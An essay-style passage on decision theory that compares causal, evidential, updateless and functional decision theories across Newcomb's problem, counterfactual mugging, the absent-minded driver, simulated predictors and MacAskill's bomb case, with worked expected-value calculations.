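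The drawback is that an agent who satisfies Autonomy can't be in Newcomb's problem as people usually describe it. She would have to believe that taking one box is strong evidence that it is full, even though her choice does nothing to fill it, and Autonomy forbids that belief. But if a predictor has an excellent record with people just like her, it's hard to see why she would be irrational to expect it to be right about her too. Some will nevertheless welcome the result because they think it explains what is odd about the problem.

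A forthcoming paper, *Deference and Decision*, which PhilPeople lists among Rothfus's work, comes closer to the three-premise argument. It concerns two principles:

- An agent should never use the value of events that her evidence rules out to assess what to do.
- If she knows what a more informed version of herself would do, she should already do the same.

The paper claims that no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with CDT and EDT whenever they agree with each other. The principle about ruled-out events is close to premise 1.

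In a story from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, a follower of EDT violates the principle of deference. She must choose one of two boxes, L and M, for an orphan called Oliver. A 90% reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. If it predicted L, L holds $100 and M holds $110. If it predicted M, L is empty and M holds $10. Oliver can see inside the boxes and begs her to take M, as he would in either case. She knows she would agree with him if he told her what the boxes contain, but without that information she values L at $90 and M at $20, so she takes L.

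Followers of CDT take M, but deference causes trouble for them in the game with visible money. Suppose that before the forecast, an agent must choose between giving $100 whatever she finds on the table and never giving. CDT and EDT both value giving at $890 and never giving at $10. But both imply that once she has seen the table, she would rather keep her $100, whether or not she finds money there. If this later self counts as a more informed version of her, deference requires her to choose never to give, and so to forgo $880.

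An updateless agent can defer to her later self here because both would give. She does so by violating the principle about ruled-out events, and she disagrees with CDT and EDT in a case where those two agree. The impossibility claim in *Deference and Decision* therefore doesn't cover updateless theories. Neither does the three-premise argument, since these theories reject premise 1.

Any such result also depends on its definition of dynamic consistency. Schwarz considers one formulation highly implausible for CDT, because a plan may maximise expected utility only as long as the agent believes she won't choose it. In the version of Newcomb insurance with a coin, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" looks best to someone who expects to take one box. Once she has taken two, she can no longer believe that she took one, so betting "wrong" no longer looks best. If a theorem's definition counts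 this as inconsistency, CDT will fail to meet it because of something that many causalists never thought a theory should avoid.

### Mismatches without predictors

Separability can also fail without a predictor, because of how an agent handles uncertainty. In a version of an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. Ticket A pays $90 if it is red or yellow, and ticket B pays $90 if it is black or yellow. A cautious agent ranks the tickets by their lowest expected payoff across the possible proportions of black and yellow.

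| What she knows | Ticket A, worst case | Ticket B, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the draw | $30 | $60 |
| The ball is not yellow | $30 | $0 |
| The ball is yellow | $90 | $90 |

Before the draw she would bind herself to ticket B, but if she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she switches to A. With yellow ruled out, B can win only on black, and in the worst case there are no black balls. If she had a single probability for each colour, she would not switch, because her choice would depend on whether red or black was more likely, both before and after the news.

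Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, find the same kind of reversal in statistical practice. A statistician often chooses a decision rule before seeing any data, because the rule has a good worst-case guarantee. *Minimax regret*, for example, selects the rule that minimises the largest expected shortfall from the best available rule across all possible states of the world. Once the data arrive, she may no longer want to follow the rule. Lim and Park mention a regulator that rejects a drug even though the trial met every published condition for approval, and a researcher who drops the estimator promised in a plan because the result is too noisy.

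A statistician who starts with one prior probability distribution and updates it by Bayes's rule doesn't have this problem. If she chooses a plan in advance to maximise expected payoff, the act it prescribes remains best after almost any data she might see. This isn't guaranteed if she uses a set of priors and a worst-case criterion, as in the urn.

Inconsistency is harder even to define for minimax rules that use no prior, because there are no beliefs to update. Starting from every possible prior doesn't help, because if the data could have occurred in every state, updating all the priors yields every possible distribution again and the statistician has learned nothing.

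Lim and Park offer a way to rationalise the rule after the fact. A minimax rule is also the best rule for someone who holds a particular "least favourable" prior, and after updating that prior she will still approve of what the rule prescribes. But the least favourable prior depends on the decision problem and the criterion, and need not resemble what the statistician believes. If she finds that prior unreasonable after seeing the data, she has reason to depart from the rule.

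Their own remedy is a form of sophistication. The statistician decides in advance how she will evaluate acts after each possible set of data, and chooses the rule that follows those evaluations. She needs probabilities for the data she might see, but not for the underlying states of the world. The approach works because her rule doesn't affect which data she will see or what an act will be worth once she has seen them. Omega's offer doesn't meet this condition, so if she used the same approach there, she would refuse to pay and forgo the $4,950.

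## Does it matter whether the copy exists?

An agent who refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging relies on knowing that the coin landed heads, so she can't win the $10,000. But if Omega made its forecast by simulating her, she might not know how the coin landed. The simulated agent also hears that it landed heads, and she sees no evidence that she is simulated. When an agent can't tell which of two positions she is in, the act she would have planned in advance may also be the best one when she has to choose. Game theorists first studied this in a problem about a forgetful driver, with no predictor.

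### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man planning his drive home from a bar. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to disaster, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other, so he can't plan to treat them differently.

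If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting is worth 2. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction.

Randomising gives him a better plan. If he continues with probability p at each junction, the plan is worth

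4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

On this plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. Suppose he now picks a new value of p for this junction and any junction still ahead. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

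which is highest when p is 1/3. He would rather exit with probability 2/3, twice as often as he planned.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that at one junction he can decide only what to do there. If he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, his options look like this:

| Where he is | Credence | Exit | Continue |
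|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 3/5 | 0 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 |
| Second junction | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected payoff | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Exiting and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves shown that the best plan is consistent if one treats the driver as a series of selves, each taking the others' behaviour as given. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they reply that we need not treat him this way. He will face identical circumstances at the next junction, so they see no reason for him to assume that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do there. A follower of EDT would raise the same objection, whereas the driver whom Aumann and colleagues describe reasons like a follower of CDT.

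A driver who follows EDT can also keep the plan if he forms his beliefs differently. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs CDT with "generalised thirding", which gives each position credence in proportion to how often the agent can expect to occupy it. It pairs EDT with "generalised double halving", under which facing the choice more often in a possible course of events doesn't make that course more probable. Every route passes at least one junction, so under double halving, reaching one gives the driver no evidence about his route. If he also assumes that he uses the same p at both junctions, he again maximises 4p − 3p² and continues with probability 2/3. The figure of 1/3 comes from using the credences that go with CDT while letting one decision settle what happens at more than one junction.

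The plan survives under CDT only if the driver can randomise. Without a random device such as a coin, exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, even if the driver varies only his present act. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is at full strength in this version, because it isn't obvious that a decision maker always has such a device.

Even if the driver randomises, he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at a junction. Grove and Halpern pointed out that he would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while he is in the bar, but would refuse it at a junction.

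This can leave him worse off. Suppose someone at every junction offers him 1.5 to stop. His best plan is to accept. But if he arrives expecting to refuse such offers and continue with probability 2/3, he values refusing at 1.6, so he refuses. If he expects to accept, he knows he must be at the first junction, and he can't get more than 1.5 by refusing. CDT therefore permits either policy if he expects to follow it, and doesn't tell him which to expect.

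### A predictor who simulates

Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega asks the real agent for $100 on heads. On tails it simulates her hearing the same request, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the simulated one pays. Anyone who hears the request is then either the real agent after heads or the simulation after tails. If she follows CDT, cares about the real agent's money, and has credence c that she is the simulation, paying has an expected gain of

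c × $10,000 − (1 − c) × $100

This is positive if c is more than 1/101 (just under 1%). If c is one half, the gain is $4,950, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the toss.

The agent can pay and still hold that only outcomes that are still possible should count. The $10,000 is still possible, because hearing that the coin landed heads doesn't prove that it did. But Nesov stipulated that Omega is honest, and here the simulated agent hears something false. If the real agent believes that Omega wouldn't mislead even a simulation, she can be sure that she is real, and she refuses.

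Simulation also changes the game in which the agent can see the money. Suppose that after the toss a perfect predictor simulates the agent finding money in the room she will *not* enter, and puts money in the room she will enter only if the simulated agent gives up $100. If she is disposed to keep her $100, the real agent never finds any money. So if she sees $1,000 on the table, she must be the simulation, and giving up $100 would cause the real agent to find $1,000. Her disposition to keep the $100 therefore gives her a reason to give it up.

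If the agent is disposed to give, she is equally likely to be real or simulated when she sees the money. Giving costs her $100 if she is real. If she is simulated, giving earns the real agent $900, because the real agent will then find $1,000 and give up $100. A follower of causal decision theory therefore gives, which is what she would have committed to in advance.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts figures on the simulation argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a detailed enough simulation of someone's thoughts is itself conscious. A participant who knows that the predictor runs one such simulation should then give equal credence to being real and being simulated. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs $1,000 if she is real, so CDT favours it by

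½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT favours it by $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, which is nearly twice as much when accuracy is close to 1. The difference arises because a follower of EDT also counts her choice as evidence of what her counterpart will do.

The argument for CDT requires the simulated participant to care about the real one, even though her own existence will probably end soon after she decides. If she doesn't care, only the possibility that she is real matters to her, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. Someone who cares only about "me", and not about a person almost exactly like her, would have trouble explaining why she cares about her own future self. It seems reasonable to assume that most people would care about the real participant, but this is an assumption about their values and doesn't follow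 from CDT.

A predictor with unreliable simulations might run three and go with the majority. Neal shows that if participants randomise and the simulations reflect this, a participant does best to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. That gains her only eight cents over always taking one box, but he thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must make a single choice.

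His formula also allows a much worse result. The participant now has a credence of 3/4 that she is one of the simulations, but her choice affects the forecast only if she is one and the other two disagree. If she expects every version of herself to take both boxes, she expects her choice to have no effect on the forecast, so taking both is worth $250 more to her than taking one. Always taking both boxes is as stable as almost always taking one, and it leaves the real participant with $1,000.

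### Predictors who don't simulate

A predictor might not simulate anyone. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is 80% accurate using some local record, such as church membership, library loans or bowling scores. CDT recommends taking both boxes here, and Neal agrees. If the participant knew exactly which influences connected her choice with the forecast, she should take both boxes whatever they were, so she should also take both when she doesn't know.

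Ahmed rejects that last step. The participant's choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns about the influences, so he sees nothing wrong with one act being rational before she learns about them and another afterwards.

Neal also argues that near-perfect prediction requires simulating thoughts, and that physics may rule this out for human beings. If he is right that only simulation could be so accurate, CDT recommends taking one box in the cases where doing so seems most compelling. The mismatch would disappear from both of his main examples. A follower of CDT plans to take one box and does so if the predictor simulates her, and she sticks to a plan to take two if the predictor relies on old church records, because binding herself won't change the records.

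Some predictors fall between these extremes, though. A follower of CDT will bind herself to one box if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. A predictor who merely noticed whether she had hired a gunman would easily meet that condition without simulating her thoughts, so the mismatch remains in such cases.

Cooper and colleagues suggest how the simulation argument might apply to other predictors. Perhaps whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent who believes that a forecast will match her choice should treat it as an exact copy of herself. This resembles FDT, except that under FDT she determines both the act and the forecast, whereas here she determines only one of them and doesn't know which. Many people who would accept that they might be a conscious simulation will still find it hard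 to believe that they might be a forecast.

### Green rooms and red rooms

In a bet devised by Yudkowsky, all the copies exist at the same time. A fair coin decides whether 18 of an agent's 20 copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms, or the reverse. If every copy in a green room accepts the bet, the group wins $1 for each copy in a green room and loses $3 for each copy in a red one. In advance, a policy of accepting is worth

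½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20

A copy who wakes in a green room may raise her probability for 18 green rooms to 9/10, as the players with urns did when they drew a green ball. Universal acceptance now looks worth

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

So she would plan to refuse but then want everyone to accept.

Yudkowsky's solution is for each copy to choose as if she controlled all similar decision processes. In 2023 Neal defended something close to standard theory in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, using the version with urns. He accepts the 9/10, but points out that no single player can make the others accept. She can only veto the bet. If each of the others with a green ball accepts with probability p, her own acceptance is worth

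10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p

in dollars. This is zero if the others refuse as agreed, and positive only if p is above about 0.955. She therefore has no reason to break the agreement. But if she is sure that everyone else will accept, she should accept too, and a group whose members all expect this loses $20 on average.

Reversing the payoffs shows why Neal wants to allow randomising. If the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one, always accepting is worth $20. Accepting with probability 0.9553 is worth $21.09, because two people are much more likely than 18 to all accept. When everyone follows this plan, a player with a green ball is indifferent between accepting and refusing, just as the driver is indifferent at a junction. Neal finds it somewhat disappointing that standard theory permits the player to follow the plan but doesn't recommend it.

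A commenter on the essay objected that the defence depends on the rule that everyone must accept. Suppose one acceptance is enough for the bet to go ahead. If all the others refuse, a player with a green ball can gain an expected $5.60 by accepting, so the agreement to refuse is unstable. Another commenter replied that the players should then accept with a small probability. If each accepts 1% of the time, the bet goes ahead about 17% of the time with 18 green balls and 2% with two, for an average gain of roughly 48 cents. At the best such probability, each player is again indifferent between accepting and refusing. But the players would have to randomise independently, which exact duplicates with identical inputs couldn't do.

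EDT has a different difficulty. If a player thinks everyone will choose as she does, her acceptance is evidence that all will accept, so the $5.60 again gives her a reason to accept. In the version with rooms, she can still refuse by using double halving, which leaves the probability at one half because some copy wakes in a green room however the coin lands. But in the version with urns, she is a particular person who has drawn a green ball, which is ordinary evidence about the urn. If she is sure the other players will choose as she does, she accepts the bet she would have bound herself to refuse.

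### Fitting beliefs to the best plan

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with exact copies, a follower of CDT who uses generalised thirding can always stick to a plan that is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues explain this using an earlier result of Oesterheld and Conitzer. For such an agent, the causal advantage of an act over her plan is proportional to how fast the plan's value in advance would rise if she shifted slightly towards that act. At the best plan, no small shift raises the value. For the driver, the value 4p − 3p² changes at the rate 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3.

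Cooper and colleagues ask whether the result extends to predictors and twins who are not exact copies. A 75% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem is easy to handle. Suppose he flips a fair coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. Thirding gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, while a rival rule that keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 gives her 1/4. Either credence is more than enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

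Their main example is harder. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice and doesn't remember the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. In one version, Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of herself. With probability 5/6, Theodora does what most of the three do, and otherwise she does the opposite. This makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

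Three policies hold up under CDT once she expects to follow them:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 2.08 |

The policy in the top row is her best, and the one below it is her worst. CDT permits both because it tests only whether she could gain by changing a single choice while her other choices stay the same. She could pick the best policy by comparing the policies' values in advance, but then that comparison would determine her choice, rather than her beliefs about where she is.

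Cooper and colleagues show that a simulation model can reproduce the dependence exactly only if the other party's behaviour is a certain kind of polynomial function of the agent's policy. They therefore develop "generalised generalised thirding", which needs no simulations. It gives an agent more credence in being a given part of her environment the more strongly that part's behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. Whenever this response is smooth enough to have a derivative, the best plan is among those that a follower of CDT can stick to.

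But infinitely many sets of credences would work equally well. The agent could replace one set with another without learning anything, so it is hard to see them as estimates of where she is. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would *justify* good policies, and a sceptic can reply that the plan is determining the beliefs.

In other problems, no reasonable beliefs lead CDT to accept the best plan. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the response to the agent's policy can change discontinuously, there is a case where CDT rejects the only best plan under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. The theory must give some credence to being an exact copy whenever that copy has a chance of existing, and it must avoid what they call "fanciful" beliefs, which give credence to positions that are certain not to occur.

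### The copy that never exists

*Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about one's place within a single possible world from a more superficial kind, in which each place one might occupy belongs to a different possible world. Someone who doesn't know whether she is Dr Evil or his duplicate has the first kind, because both exist, and so does a participant in Newcomb's problem who may be a simulation. In a version of counterfactual mugging where the simulation is run only if the coin lands tails, the uncertainty is superficial. The real agent hears the request if the coin landed heads and the simulated one hears it if the coin landed tails, so the agent who hears it is uncertain only about how the coin landed. Exactly one person hears the request either way, so thirding and its rivals agree that the probability of heads is one half.

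If Omega makes its forecast without simulating anyone, nobody hears the request on tails. An agent who hears it can then conclude that the coin landed heads, and no rule for dividing credence among existing people will make her doubt it. Omega still makes a forecast on tails, however, and the method of Cooper and colleagues would let her give credence to being that forecast and therefore pay. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice would have to believe, while looking at a low card, that she might be part of Bob's thinking about what she would do with one. The essay instead appeals to an "observation counterfactual", which requires her to imagine what the world would be like if she had observed something else, but not to doubt what she sees.

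A copy's existence is not enough to remove the mismatch either. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins wearing shoes of different colours. If each twin looks down and concludes that she can't be the other, CDT recommends defecting, however closely their choices match. To keep the best plan, she would have to give some credence to being the other twin, even though she can see that she isn't wearing that twin's shoes. A predictor who uses a simulation avoids this problem only by giving the simulation all the evidence that the real agent will have. Otherwise, he would be predicting her choice in a different situation.

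The copy therefore matters to a follower of CDT only if, given everything she has observed, she might be the copy, and she can't be a copy that never exists.

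## Do theories that choose whole policies escape, and at what cost?

An updateless agent can be certain that she is real and that the coin landed heads, and still pay Omega. She uses what she sees only to look up the action her policy assigns to it, not to work out which outcomes are still possible.

Suppose she is playing the game with visible money and finds $1,000 on the table in room H. She compares policies, each of which specifies an act for everything she might observe. She evaluates them using the probabilities she held before the toss and the forecast, allowing for how the predictor would respond to each policy. The best policy is to give up $100 whenever she finds money, which has an expected value of $891. She follows it and gives up the $100.

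If someone had offered to bind her to a policy before the toss, she would have ranked the same policies by the same values. Her act therefore can't differ from her plan, provided she keeps the same prior probabilities and the same view of what depends on her policy.

In the game with the unseen forecast, she doesn't even need the link between the two rooms that followers of EDT and of updating FDT rely on. Writing "give" in the entry for room H costs her $100 if the coin lands heads and earns her $1,000 if it lands tails, so on average it gains her

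½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450

whatever her policy says about room T.

### Two ingredients of functional decision theory

FDT differs from CDT in its account of what depends on a choice and in that it does not update. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences using mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, such as the agent's act, the prediction and her payoff, and arrows showing which variables affect which. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs.

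The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent she is. No arrow runs from the act itself to the prediction. If both boxes are transparent, an arrow also runs from the prediction to the act, because she sees what the predictor did before she chooses.

A follower of CDT intervenes on her act, which breaks its link to the rule that would normally produce it, and she holds fixed what she has seen. An updateless agent intervenes on the rule instead, and takes into account everything the rule affects through the prediction, including what she will see.

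Theories can also draw the graph's arrows differently. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, run the same source code. CDT uses a physical graph, where changing one twin's policy means changing the physical result of compiling the code on her machine, so the other twin's policy stays the same. FDT uses a logical graph, where changing one twin's policy means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so both policies change.

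The theories then choose as follows:

| Theory | Both boxes transparent and full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Defect |
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Cooperate |
| FDT | Take one | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the choice depends only on whether the theory updates, but updating makes no difference in the twin case because the agent has observed nothing to update on.

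Unlike the twin, a counterfactual copy is ruled out by the agent's evidence, so a link between her choice and the copy's can help her only if she refuses to update on that evidence. If she refuses, the link need not be logical, as long as her policy causally affects the forecast.

Refusing to update also fixes a weakness of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter only if the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or if the rumour is true and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is a sure sign that she has no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house has no termites and has no effect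 on whether there are termites. An updateless follower of EDT therefore refuses to pay.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only the correlations between agents' rules and what happens to them, whereas FDT needs an account of logical dependence that it still lacks.

This substitute avoids several objections from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but different algorithms if it means the same thing as here. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm is a matter of interpretation, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice. He also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots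 tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories in comments on MacAskill's post, agrees that the lack of an account of logical dependence is a serious problem, but he doubts that any theory can avoid it. He is also less sure than MacAskill that one-boxing is right when the predictor uses such crude methods. Either way, an agent who relies only on correlations doesn't need to know which algorithm a predictor is running, though if she is updateless, she still has to ignore what she has observed.

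### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known case makes this look very unattractive. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if theprediction was that she would take the right one, and put nothing in it if the prediction was that she would take the left one.

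The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so no future benefit can justify a sacrifice now.

Followers of CDT and EDT take the right box and pay $100. A follower of FDT takes the left box and burns to death. Let L be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death. If her policy is to take the left box even on seeing a bomb, she almost certainly finds no bomb there, and her expected loss is L divided by a trillion trillion. If her policy is to take the right box on seeing a bomb, she almost certainly loses $100. The first policy is better if L is less than $10²⁶. Anyone who would cross a busy road to collect $100 accepts a far greater risk of death for the same sum.

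MacAskill thinks the case shows that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act with the best result. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, whatever it says about choice under uncertainty.

Demski replies that taking the left box is best given the probabilities that define the problem. He compares the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds. The comparison explains why the policy is attractive in advance, but a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, whereas the agent looking at the bomb can still save her life by paying $100.

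Demski also argues that a decision problem should include some account of how agents come to face it. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so Demski thinks we may judge a choice by its results across everything that could have happened. If the description said only that one box kills and the other costs $100, an updateless agent would pay the $100. Followers of CDT and EDT see no relevant difference between this problem and MacAskill's.

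Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder version of the same result. Their blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent unless she pays $1,000, and he starts it only if he expects her to pay. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that he has made a mistake. If his error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. The bomb case has the same structure, but the loss is much worse and the error much rarer.

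The description of the bomb case does not specify what the simulated agent saw. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that if the simulated agent saw an empty left box, she took it. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has erred. The forecast did not depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb, so even an updateless agent pays the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

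If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, an agent who sees one may be the simulation. Suppose she follows CDT, cares about the real agent, and expects to take the left box. She should then be almost certain that she is simulated, since the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb, and taking the left box keeps the real agent safe. But if she expects to take the right box, she is as likely to be real as simulated, and switching to the left would risk her life to save $100. CDT permits either disposition. Someone who cares only about herself, and not about the real agent if she is the simulation, has no reason to take the left box. The commenter noted that updateless theories can't represent such a person's values, because they rank whole histories of the world rather than an individual's place in one.

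### Whose probabilities?

One might worry that an updateless agent can't learn if her prior probabilities determine what she does. MacAskill imagines someone who, according to her prior, prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones. She then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He argues that she should still choose avocado if the choice is judged by her prior.

Demski answers that the agent can adopt the policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like, which is better even by her prior than always choosing avocado. An updateless agent can respond to evidence because her policy specifies an act for each thing she might learn. When her act after one observation doesn't affect her payoff after another, the best policy leads to the same acts as updating.

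It is different when the branches affect one another. Suppose that a coin has landed heads and a predictor asks the agent for $100 without saying who he is. With probability q he is the ordinary mugger, who would have given her $10,000 on tails if she were disposed to pay on heads. Otherwise he is a contrarian like No-mega, but one who would have given her the $10,000 only on tails, if she were disposed to refuse. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

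- paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × q × $10,000 = 5,000q − 50 dollars
- refusing: ½ × (1 − q) × $10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000q dollars

Paying is the better policy only if q is above 0.505. At q = 0.6, paying is worth $2,950 and refusing is worth $2,000. If the two kinds of predictor are equally likely, refusing is better by $50. Someone who updates on the coin refuses whatever q is, so she never has to estimate it.

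Even if the predictor proves that he is the ordinary mugger, an updateless agent may still have reason not to pay. A contrarian might reward people who would refuse a mugger who had proved his identity. The agent's response to the proof would then affect what she would have received from the contrarian, so she still gives him his original weight. A defender of paying Omega can't tell her that No-mega became much less likely once Omega appeared, because she doesn't update on Omega's appearance. To have reason to pay, she needs a prior that favours predictors who reward payment, and evidence about which predictor she has met may not make up for a prior that favours the others.

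### Planning from which point?

"Before any evidence arrived" could mean before the toss, before the agent adopted the theory or before she was born. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, she already knows how the coin landed when she first considers the deal, so she has to construct an earlier standpoint she never occupied.

It would be less strange to plan from the beliefs she held when she became updateless. But if she already knew by then how the coin had landed, paying would look like a pure loss. She would refuse, even though she might earlier have wanted to bind herself to pay. As with son-of-CDT, planning from a fixed set of beliefs keeps her consistent from then on, but her choices can still conflict with her earlier plans.

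Choosing a policy from too early a standpoint causes a different problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who is sure that having children would make her miserable, but who would rather exist in misery than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she would quite possibly not exist, so FDT advises her to have them. To reason this way, she must treat her choice as linked to her father's and disregard that she has already been born. Schwarz remarks that in this situation followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

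Demski's requirement that a problem come with an account of how agents enter it would settle which standpoint to use for a problem on paper, since the account specifies the starting probabilities. But someone who finds herself being asked for $100 has to supply the account herself, and different accounts may lead to different answers.

The difficulty is greatest when the uncertain fact is mathematical. Suppose that instead of a coin, Omega uses a digit of pi so far along that the agent has no idea what it is. If the digit is even, Omega asks her for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it been even. Before anyone calculates the digit, she can reasonably treat even and odd as equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, just as it was with the coin, and she would bind herself to it.

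She then does the calculation and finds that the digit is even. Unlike the coin, which might have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd, so if her standpoint includes all the truths of arithmetic, paying is worth −$100. An agent who updates on calculations but not on coins therefore plans to pay and then refuses, so the mismatch arises even in a theory that ranks whole policies.

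She can avoid this by planning from a standpoint at which she doesn't know the digit, but she then has to decide how much arithmetic to forget. Hardly anyone would pay an Omega who said that the $10,000 had depended on whether 2 + 2 was odd. If she keeps only what she knew before she started to calculate, an agent who calculates faster would refuse where a slower one pays. Demski says that doing best by the prior is a clear standard for one-player games but doesn't yet cover logical uncertainty or games with several players.

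### Can an updateless agent want a different theory?

An agent who follows an updateless theory has no reason to replace it if her winnings depend only on her policy. Any other decision procedure would also give her some policy, and she already follows the one she values most. This argument can fail if other people respond to how she decides as well as to what she would do.

A participant in an online discussion used such a game against timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Omega has built two programs that follow TDT and can't rewrite themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares how the other does. An agent then designs a third player, and Omega shows its source code to the two programs. Finally, Omega picks two of the three players at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either of them who the opponent is.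 A player's payoffs are these:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the designer submits a CDT player, which will defect. If Omega picks one of its own two TDT programs, that program's opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT program, which will make the same choice, or the CDT player. Cooperating is therefore worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0, or 2.5. Defecting is worth 1, because the other TDT program would then defect too. So both TDT programs cooperate, and the CDT player gets 6 if Omega picks it.

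If the designer submits a TDT player instead, all three cooperate and her player gets only 5. A designer who follows TDT can work this out, so she submits the CDT player.

That alone might not trouble a defender of TDT, since a tool need not reason as its maker does. But if the designer has to play the game herself and can rewrite herself before Omega shows her code to the programs, then by TDT's own standard she should become an agent who defects. The programs can't rewrite themselves, so her decision to do so doesn't mean that they will do the same. She would have the same kind of reason to discard her theory as a follower of CDT has before facing Newcomb's problem.

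Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is stable, as far as they know, in problems they call fair, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They grant that no theory does best everywhere, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

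This restriction doesn't seem to exclude the three-player game. The designer's choice seems fair, because she understands the game and her payoff depends only on which player she submits. FDT does well here too, but it gets her the best result, 6, by recommending that she submit a player that follows a rival theory, CDT.

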